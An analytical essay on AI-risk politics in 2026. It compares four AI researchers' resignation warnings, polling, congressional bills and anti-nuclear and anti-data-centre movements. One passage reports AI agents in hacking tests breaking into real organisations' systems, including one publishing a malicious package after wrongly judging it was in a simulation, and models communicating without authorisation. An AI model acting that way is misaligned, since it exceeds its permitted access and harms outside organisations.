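In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race would be to "burn" the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. PauseAI bans illegal activity and condemned the attack, but opponents of AI safety could easily link the attack to the movement.

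The more prominent a supporter is, the more their downfall can damage the field. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in an American court in 2023, had been a major donor to AI safety and to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field came. Leicht thinks his fall hurt the field badly, even though few people followed that part of the story.

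Having many advocates spreads this risk only if the public blames a disgraced advocate alone. Suppose each prominent advocate has a 5% chance per year of doing something that discredits them. A cause with one champion then has a 5% chance per year of losing its whole reputation, while a cause with ten advocates has a 40% chance that at least one will be disgraced. If the public blames only that person, the cause loses about a tenth of its credibility. If people blame everyone who shares the concern, the cause with ten advocates is far worse off than the cause with one. Leicht fears that people will blame everyone, because most know so little about AI safety that they will judge all of it by whatever makes the news.

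Party ties cause much the same problem, but only with the other party. Musk was the most famous signatory of the 2023 letter and two years later was working for President Trump, which would have made him unacceptable to most Democrats as a leader. Sanders would have the same trouble with Republicans. Bengio, Hinton and Russell have mostly avoided this by remaining scientists, but none of them can promise a legislator any votes. Bores could at least show that voters cared, but he did it as a Democrat in one of the most Democratic districts in the country.

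## Four AI resignations with similar warnings and different effects

Jacob Coxon had none of these advocates' standing when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within two days, though, senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders had responded to his warning. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* lists him among the core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but few people outside the industry knew his name. Three better-known researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, which allows a rough comparison.

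### What the four people said

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and explained his reasons to the *New York Times*. A year later Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in the same week as the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Most of the details in the table come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

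| Departure | Standing at the time | Wording | Reach | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton**, Google, May 2023 | Turing Award winner, eminent in his field | General AI could come much sooner than he had thought; 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | Newspaper interview, with no comparable count | Nothing comparable within days |
| **Leike**, OpenAI, May 2024 | Senior safety researcher | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | Nothing comparable |
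| **Sharma**, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety researcher | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Nothing comparable |
| **Coxon**, Anthropic, September 2026 | Little-known model developer | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views within days | Cruz, Sanders, House Democrats and British politicians called for action or voiced alarm |

These counts are only a rough guide to how many people read each post. X, where the last three posted, counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. But Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, a gap too large for the counting method to explain.

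Leike complained about one company's priorities, though Lichtenberg calls his post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He said many at OpenAI were building it anyway because they hadn't taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but thought they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reproduces his thread at length.

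The wording could therefore explain some of the difference. Coxon gave a date, put the death toll at everyone and reported what insiders say in private. In the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share climate information, so a blunter warning might well be shared more widely. It is less clear that the same wording would move people to act, since extinction came last of the four harms in Social Change Lab's British trial.

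### Why Coxon's warning spread

Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he thought present models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior people tend to worry more. This support mattered because Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, which outsiders could not check.

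Agreement among experts wasn't new, however. Sutskever had left OpenAI alongside Leike, and hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in the month Hinton left Google. But it was unusual for current employees to confirm a departing colleague's account within a day. The post had already drawn nearly 76 million views in its first hours, so the endorsements probably did more for its credibility with politicians than for its initial reach.

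The order of events also suggests that the money Coxon gave up does not explain his warning's reach. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to call his warning a marketing stunt. But he said this on the Wednesday, after his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Most of the audience had seen the warning before they could have known about the shares. He also still held equity in OpenAI.

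In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This was milder than his post, which claimed that neither company was acting responsibly. Few people who shared the post would have seen the qualification.

The summer's break-ins are a stronger explanation. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In one, by Anthropic's account, a model recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then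 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted this account in a letter to Dario Amodei and complained that the company was withholding its logs.

The break-ins meet most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were rare, the victims were identifiable, and the public and officials learned of them at about the same time, although an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May. But ordinary people could not see the harm, and most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack. Congress noticed sooner, and two House members introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Coxon cited the attack as a warning shot in the thread, where many readers probably heard of it for the first time.

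Hinton, Leike and Sharma all spoke before the break-ins, which fits this explanation well, but the dates also fit an explanation based on public anger over data centres. Lichtenberg points out that three separate trackers found American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. Hinton and Leike had no such anger to draw on when they resigned, and Sharma resigned just as it was forming. With only four cases, the timing can't separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of anger over data centres.

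In the first days, politicians talked about extinction, hacking and shutting systems down, and hardly mentioned electricity bills. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the post "exhibit number 739" for his bill to require an off switch. If resentment of data centres had been the main cause, more politicians would probably have mentioned data centres. The resentment may still have persuaded them that criticising AI companies was safe.

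Chance probably played a large part too. Suppose 1 million people see a post at first, and each group that sees it shares it with a new group 90% as large. The post reaches 10 million people in total (1 million divided by 1 − 0.9). If each new group is instead 99% as large as the one before, the total is 100 million. A post that people are 10% more likely to share can therefore reach ten times as many people.

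A few famous readers can supply that extra tenth. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* names the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang among those who commented on Coxon's post. After that, the post's popularity became news, as in the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described. We can't know how much Ackman's comment contributed to the post's spread.

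The most likely explanation combines these. The break-ins and the data centres had made people more willing to pass on a warning about AI, and luck and blunt wording then made this one spread much further than the others. Sharma and Coxon resemble the instigators in Granovetter's two crowds, who do nearly the same thing but are surrounded by people with different thresholds for joining in.

### Opinion moved less clearly than salience

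Americans were uneasy about AI before Coxon resigned, and it is hard to tell whether he made them more uneasy. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on 16 September that half of voters in a new survey thought AI was moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll conducted the same month, 64% of Americans said it had been developing too fast. These results differ by about 14 points even though they come from the same few weeks. A similar gap between polls from before and after the resignation would therefore prove very little unless both polls had asked the same people the same question in the same way.

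The evidence on salience is better, because David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), regularly ranks the importance of 39 issues. Its surveys on 22–25 January placed AI 29th, though AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Similarly, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93% for the cost of living.

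By early October, AI had climbed to 22nd in the ranking that thezvi relays, roughly tied with crime, after the one-week jump mentioned earlier. Worry that builds slowly doesn't usually produce such a sudden change, and Coxon is an obvious possible cause. But Amodei's own call for a slowdown and further news about the break-ins came in the same weeks. Also, if many issues have nearly the same score, a small change in score could move an issue seven places.

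AI was still not a leading issue. It ranked 11th of the 16 issues Pew Research Center asked about in its October report, just behind gun policy and abortion. Pew found that 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. But in mid-September, voters had trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026).

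Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in an exit poll after the 3 November election, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This much higher figure doesn't show that AI had become more important than it was in Pew's survey, because the exit poll combined two answers, "crucial" and "major", and two subjects, AI and data centres. Someone who voted on the price of electricity could truthfully have said yes.

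### What Congress and the companies did next

Coxon's resignation made it much easier to get lawmakers' attention in Washington. Nate Soares of MIRI told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer, as quoted by thezvi, that he used to struggle to get it. But when he arranged to see one representative, about six came through the room, asking basic questions such as how much time was left. Some were already familiar with the subject. Casar had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, and it had convinced him that the danger was real.

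A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI. One senator displayed a slide about Hugging Face, and another asked whether they should simply ban AI systems from improving themselves. One enthusiastic viewer said that every senator there wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers. The hearing was about the break-ins, and Coxon was not among the five witnesses.

But the timing was bad for passing a law. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) concluded in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had reached the agenda just as the politicians were leaving to campaign.

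The companies made promises instead. Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down. Coxon may have hastened it, but Amodei had already signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s story on the resignation, also noted that he and other Anthropic executives had already asked for a slowdown.

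Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December, describes the accord's measures, which include internal and external safety auditors, as largely voluntary. A White House task force has since told the developers of the most advanced models to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, but a company that misses it would not be breaking a law.

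More than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an October letter that voluntary commitments weren't enough. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack and keep a register of serious incidents. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the EU's AI Act already covered the risk. Yann LeCun didn't sign because he regards the break-ins as engineering failures. The letter's demand and LeCun's objection were both about the break-ins, so the letter might well have appeared even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

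### Bills before and after the resignation

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu promoted with Coxon's post, is a good example of a proposal that was ready before a problem arose to attach it to. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

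Yet the bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November. Policy entrepreneurs benefit from having a draft ready first, but that draft may not fit the event that draws attention to it.

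Stronger bills followed after the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan, grew out of a June draft. It is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
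- *The SAFE AI Act*, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models become more capable.

The last of these comes closest to what Coxon wanted. In his thread he was hopeful about agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and thought that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which could be too late if Coxon is right about the pace. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

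This had not led to any federal law by early December. The table leaves out the state laws described earlier because governors had signed all of them before Coxon resigned.

| Development | Result so far | Already under way on 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' statements and meetings | Attention | Partly, because of the break-ins |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI | Attention | No, but the break-ins were its subject |
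| Amodei's call to slow down | Promise | Yes, he had signed the July letter |
| White House accord | Promise, with a deadline for hiring auditors | Not publicly |
| October letter from scientists | Demand, which the EU's technology chief rebuffed | No, but it concerned the break-ins |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Yes |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | New bill and draft | Not publicly |
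| Binding federal law | None | No |

### The midterm elections

The elections improved the prospects for these bills by giving Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties also started an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

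Candidates had decided that AI was worth talking about. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies used paid messages about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, so it has reason to make the trend look important. By its own count, most messages were about living costs, data centres or corruption, and only some warned of AI's dangers.

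It is equally hard to credit Coxon with the election results. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that political groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in the state, who lost. But most of the Republicans supported by Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic, also lost. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) adds that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI.

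A few winners did campaign on AI. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored an AI law in Colorado, won a House seat, and so did William Lawrence of Michigan, who opposed local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Unlike people who write letters or resign, they will have votes in the new Congress. The president can still veto what Congress passes, and WPXI found no agreement in December on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

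### Champion or trigger?

Coxon does not yet meet the definition of a champion. His warning reached more people than any single statement by the better-known advocates had, and it reached lawmakers without his seeking them out. But there is little sign that the people who care about AI risk treat him as their leader. Legislators wrote the bills, Hinton and Bengio signed the scientists' letter, and Soares took the meetings. So far Coxon's role has been more like that of Rock Hudson, whose death from AIDS changed how officials treated a problem others had been describing for years.

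Three months is a short time to judge Coxon. Rachel Carson testified before a Senate subcommittee a year after *Silent Spring* appeared, and Coxon could do something similar or found an organisation. He has some of what he would need, including inside knowledge of two companies and a reputation for having given up money on principle. But others have already begun organising. In December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The group modelled the campaign on the nuclear Freeze of the 1980s.

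The four resignations show that a speaker can get a great deal of attention without being famous. They can't show why Coxon succeeded, because nearly every factor that might explain his success was present in his case and weak or absent in the other three. Commentators also picked these four because people had heard of them, and some equally blunt resignations may have gone unnoticed.

Later departures should make a better comparison. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the weeks after Coxon, saying that AI was progressing too fast for him to keep working on chips that would speed it up. By then the break-ins had happened, data centres were just as unpopular, and Coxon himself had primed the public. If many resignations like O'Callahan's pass with little notice, the public mood alone can't explain Coxon's audience, and his wording, his timing or luck must have mattered more.

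## Political change without a leader: nuclear plants and data centres

American towns were turning away data centres well before Jacob Coxon resigned, and few people could have named a leader of the residents who pushed for this. Opponents of nuclear power stations worked in much the same way in the 1970s. The two campaigns are probably the best evidence that people can change policy without a national figurehead, though both were more organised than they looked.

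### How groups without leaders work and fail

A group that chooses no leaders usually has some anyway. Jo Freeman (1970), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued from her experience of the women's liberation movement that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure, whether or not it means to. She thought a few friends who talk between meetings make most of the decisions, and nobody can vote them out because they hold no office. Journalists also need somebody to quote, so if a movement doesn't choose a spokesperson, they will pick one, who can become famous as its leader.

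Freeman thought leaderless groups were good for sharing experiences but bad at getting things done. Cathy Levine objected in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that Freeman had maligned them, and that formal structures would bring back the hierarchy women were trying to escape. Formal organisations have cliques too, but their members at least know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

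In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci found a related weakness in protests organised online. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses and loudspeakers, which gave them practice in making decisions together. Organisers can now use social media to gather a similar crowd in days, without that practice. The movement then tends to repeat its first tactic because it has no accepted way to choose another. It also has difficulty negotiating, because nobody can promise that the others will keep to a deal.

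The usual defence of leaderless movements is that they have no leader for opponents to arrest, discredit or buy off. Suppose five independent groups oppose a factory, and the company has a 50% chance of winning over each one. The chance that all five give up is only about 3%, and a single holdout can still go to court. But if the groups want a compromise and each has a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance that all five accept is also about 3%. Leaderless movements should therefore be better at stopping things than at agreeing on rules.

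### Wyhl and Seabrook

In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg in West Germany picked Wyhl, a village on the Rhine, for a nuclear power station. Nearby winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would keep the sun off their grapes. Wyhl stood to gain money, and 55% of its voters agreed in January 1975 to sell the land. Most of the opposition came from the surrounding villages and from Alsace, across the river in France, where some of the same people were already occupying the site of a planned lead factory.

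Several hundred people occupied the Wyhl site that February, the day after work began. Police removed them two days later, but about 28,000 people came to protest that weekend, and many retook the site. They held it for more than eight months while lawyers fought the building permit. A court stopped construction in 1977 on safety grounds, and a higher court reversed that ruling in 1982. By then electricity demand had fallen short of the forecasts. In 1983 the state's premier said the region wouldn't need the station for another ten years, and the utility never built it.

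Wyhl was a model for the Clamshell Alliance, which New England activists formed in 1976 to stop two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. The alliance consisted of small local groups and made decisions by consensus. In May 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied the site, and the state held many of them in armouries for up to two weeks, which made the protest national news.

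The following year, state officials offered the alliance a legal rally instead of another occupation. The alliance's coordinators accepted without the agreement of all the local groups, according to Barbara Epstein's *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991). About 20,000 people came to the rally, but many members felt that an unofficial leadership had overruled them, and the alliance split. The episode illustrates both Freeman's hidden leaders and Tufekci's negotiating problem, because someone had to answer the state before a deadline and nobody had the authority to do it.

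Seabrook's first reactor received its full licence in 1990. The second never opened, and the plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Voters may have hurt the company more than the occupiers did. In 1978 they replaced a governor who supported charging electricity customers for the plant while it was still being built. The legislature banned the charge the next year, and the company then had to borrow more.

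### Protest, prices and accidents

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had already collapsed by 1975, so neither the mass arrests at Seabrook in 1977 nor the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 can explain the collapse. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which would double demand in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 2.5% a year, or 28% over ten years, so utilities had ordered far more power stations than they needed.

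Protest and cost are hard to separate at plants already under construction, though. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12%, for example, would owe $240 million in interest for each year that a lawsuit or hearing delayed the opening. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also led to new safety rules that required expensive changes to half-built reactors.

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. American and German opponents could use courts and licensing hearings to cause long delays, while the French had few such opportunities. France also had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died, but it later got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. The French state also backed its utility's borrowing, so access to the courts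 isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

Large crowds didn't guarantee success in West Germany either. About 100,000 people marched against a reactor at Brokdorf in 1981, and it opened in October 1986, less than six months after Chernobyl. Chernobyl did lead the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government, to resolve in August 1986 to abandon it within ten years. They didn't pass a phase-out law until 2002, in coalition with the Greens, a party that had grown partly out of protests like the one at Wyhl. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

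Protest therefore seems to have mattered most where it delayed a plant whose economic case was weakening. In Germany, it also brought people into politics who stayed long enough to write the law, but by then they had a party with elected leaders.

### Who counts the blocked data centres

Opposition to data centres grew much faster. By September 2026, according to Lichtenberg, at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one nearby, a higher share than for nuclear plants. In an NBC exit poll that November, 76% opposed local data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). Many people also seem to object to data centres outside their own area. In an ABC News poll cited in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), 72% opposed data centres in their own community and 66% opposed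 building more anywhere in the country.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of this opposition's effect: it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Many news outlets repeated the figure. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes as an AI intelligence firm. Data Center Watch publishes a free newsletter on political risks to data centres but sells its project-by-project data, so most readers can't check the individual cases. Its business depends on people taking the risk seriously, although its customers presumably include developers, who would notice large mistakes.

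The total includes both projects that opponents stopped and projects they only delayed, so a $5 billion data centre that waits three months for a zoning hearing could add as much as one that a council rejects. Opposition also isn't the only reason for delay, as Data Center Watch itself warned in an earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. In February 2026, before most of these disputes, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the year's planned data centres to open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) attributes the delays to power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.

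The count for April to June was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), but only to 843 in the second. For July to September, another tracker, Relae, counted 16 data centres worth $64 billion stopped by community opposition, compared with seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae counted only cancellations, so its total can't show whether opposition grew or shrank after June.

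Bernie Sanders is the closest thing these residents have to a national leader, but many of them were active before he was. He introduced a bill for a national moratorium on 25 March 2026, when most of the first quarter's delays had probably already happened. Data Center Watch had by then also counted about $156 billion of blocked or delayed projects in 2025. Local people were leading the opposition, including Black environmental groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that dispute. There is also some national coordination, since protesters held 142 demonstrations in 42 states on one weekend in July.

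### Refusals and the buildings they stopped

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. But only five of the 40 were full bans and nine had no legal force, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large facilities. Organisers also tend to force votes where they expect to win. Still, technology companies and their allies outspent the organisers by about 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, and lost nearly everywhere. This supports the argument that a movement with hundreds of local leaders is hard to buy off.

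Governors also acted. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed the industry but moved over the summer to pause or restrict it. Abbott's order covered about 1,800 data centres, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), though developers probably wouldn't have built all of them anyway. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). Before the vote, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) had found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, but a governor who fears losing votes may act whether or not the fear is justified.

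There is much weaker evidence that all this has slowed AI. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data centre industries, compared more than 300 local moratoriums, and a pause ordered by New York's governor, with planned projects. It found that they would probably delay just three. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that those three total 2.3 gigawatts, out of about 21 gigawatts planned in the areas covered. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open across the country in 2027. The firm left out Abbott's order, whose effect was not yet known.

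Moratoriums often fail to stop planned projects because they usually freeze new applications without cancelling existing approvals, and many expire before a developer needs the next permit. Michigan has 45 moratoriums, but they affect almost no planned capacity. Some moratoriums don't target a particular project, since towns have begun to adopt them before any developer arrives. Harpersville, Alabama, for example, adopted a six-month moratorium after companies approached its neighbours.

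Both counts could be accurate. Data Center Watch includes projects that ran into lawsuits or refusals, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums and capacity due fairly soon, much of which is already under construction. A company that loses in one county and builds in the next would add a project to the first count but perhaps nothing to the second. The economics also differ from those of nuclear power in the 1970s, when demand was falling short. Companies leased a record 18 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide between July and September, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). With demand this strong, delay gives them little reason to give up.

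### What made refusal possible

Opponents of reactors and data centres had four advantages in common, most of which a campaign about losing control of AI would lack.

| | Nuclear power stations | Data centres | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearby site** | Wyhl, Seabrook | Hundreds of communities | None, since a system trained anywhere could affect everyone |
| **Visible cost** | Charges on bills, fear of accidents | Electricity bills, water, noise | Mostly forecasts, plus break-ins that few people noticed |
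| **Permit to refuse** | Building and operating licences | Zoning, grid connections | No American licence for training a model |
| **Local organisers** | Winegrowers, Clamshell's groups | More than 800 groups | A few small campaigns |

These advantages replace much of what a champion does. Nobody has to explain the danger to residents who can see the site from their homes. Residents already know one another, and a hearing gives them a date, a place and a demand, which solves the coordination problem that Schelling described. A council can also reject a project without anybody having to draft a complicated law.

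People may also oppose a project in a neighbouring town. Wyhl's neighbours worried about the fog but had no share of the payment for the land. Similarly, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota.

### Risks without an address

Opponents of superintelligence may struggle to slow it through local refusals of data centres, which advanced AI needs, because a developer can usually look elsewhere. If a company has 50 suitable sites and each community has a 5% chance of accepting, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The nuclear industry had fewer sites to choose from, because a reactor also needs plenty of cooling water and stable ground.

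Companies can also meet many of the residents' demands without changing anything about AI, by paying for grid upgrades, using less water and building quieter cooling systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, has already proposed laws that would make large data centres cover their electricity costs and disclose their water use. If half of the 76% who oppose a local data centre accepted one on those terms, opposition would fall to 38%, and the remaining opponents would include those who fear AI itself. Companies may therefore be able to satisfy most of the movement's members, even though it is hard to buy off leader by leader.

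Sanders' bill tries to connect the two causes. According to Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile account, it would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release. People angry about their electricity bills would then help win a safety rule that few of them had asked for. This is a clever way to supply the missing permit, but it also gives the two sides of the coalition reason to hold out for different things, and somebody would have to decide when to settle.

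The risk of losing control of AI could become more visible without being tied to a place, for example if there were a serious accident or if a system that people use every day started disobeying them. Workers could also refuse to build or install a system at their own company, which would give the risk something like a local site. None of this has yet produced hundreds of groups with the power to reject anything.

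### From a local veto to a wider rule

Refusals can spread to higher levels of government. In 1976 California stopped approving new reactors until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of their waste, and other states passed similar restrictions. The US Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983, but only because the state had an economic reason for it, since radiation safety was a federal matter. A town that turns down a data centre over water or power therefore has fairly familiar legal grounds. If Congress ever reserves AI safety for the federal government, courts could overturn a town's refusal if it was based on the risk that the models might escape human control.

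Higher levels of government can also cancel a local veto. After Chernobyl, Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation around the Seabrook nuclear plant, just across its border. The federal regulator then changed its rules so that it could accept the utility's own plan. A similar refusal by a county on Long Island kept the finished Shoreham reactor from operating commercially, but there the plant's own state also opposed it. Data centre opponents have met the same problem. A county in Texas dropped its one-year ban after a developer sued, and the Trump administration wants to put data centres on federal land, partly to get around local opposition.

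The only measure to win broad agreement in Congress so far is a mild one. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging large data centres for the grid upgrades they need. Critics point out that regulators could consider the charge and then not impose it. Senate Democrats blocked even this bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A national data centre moratorium had few supporters in Congress in July (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026), but two weeks after the election leading House Democrats called for one (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The local votes probably helped to persuade them. The president could still veto a moratorium.

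Getting other countries to agree is harder still. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening their only nuclear power station, which was already finished, and parliament banned nuclear power within weeks. But Austria couldn't stop the Czechs from opening a reactor at Temelín, near the Austrian border, in 2000, despite years of protests. Opposition to data centres has also crossed borders, but protests in many countries don't amount to an agreement between their governments. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* reports that more than 100 groups began protests in 15 European countries on 6 November.

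Sanders' bill would put pressure on other countries by banning exports of AI computing hardware to those without comparable laws. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The bill's ban would work only while those countries depended on American hardware, and someone would still have to negotiate what counted as a comparable law. The campaign for the nuclear ban treaty had no indispensable leader either, but it had a staff, a common text and friendly governments that could negotiate on its behalf. The groups fighting data centres would need something similar, but most of them formed to stop a single data centre.
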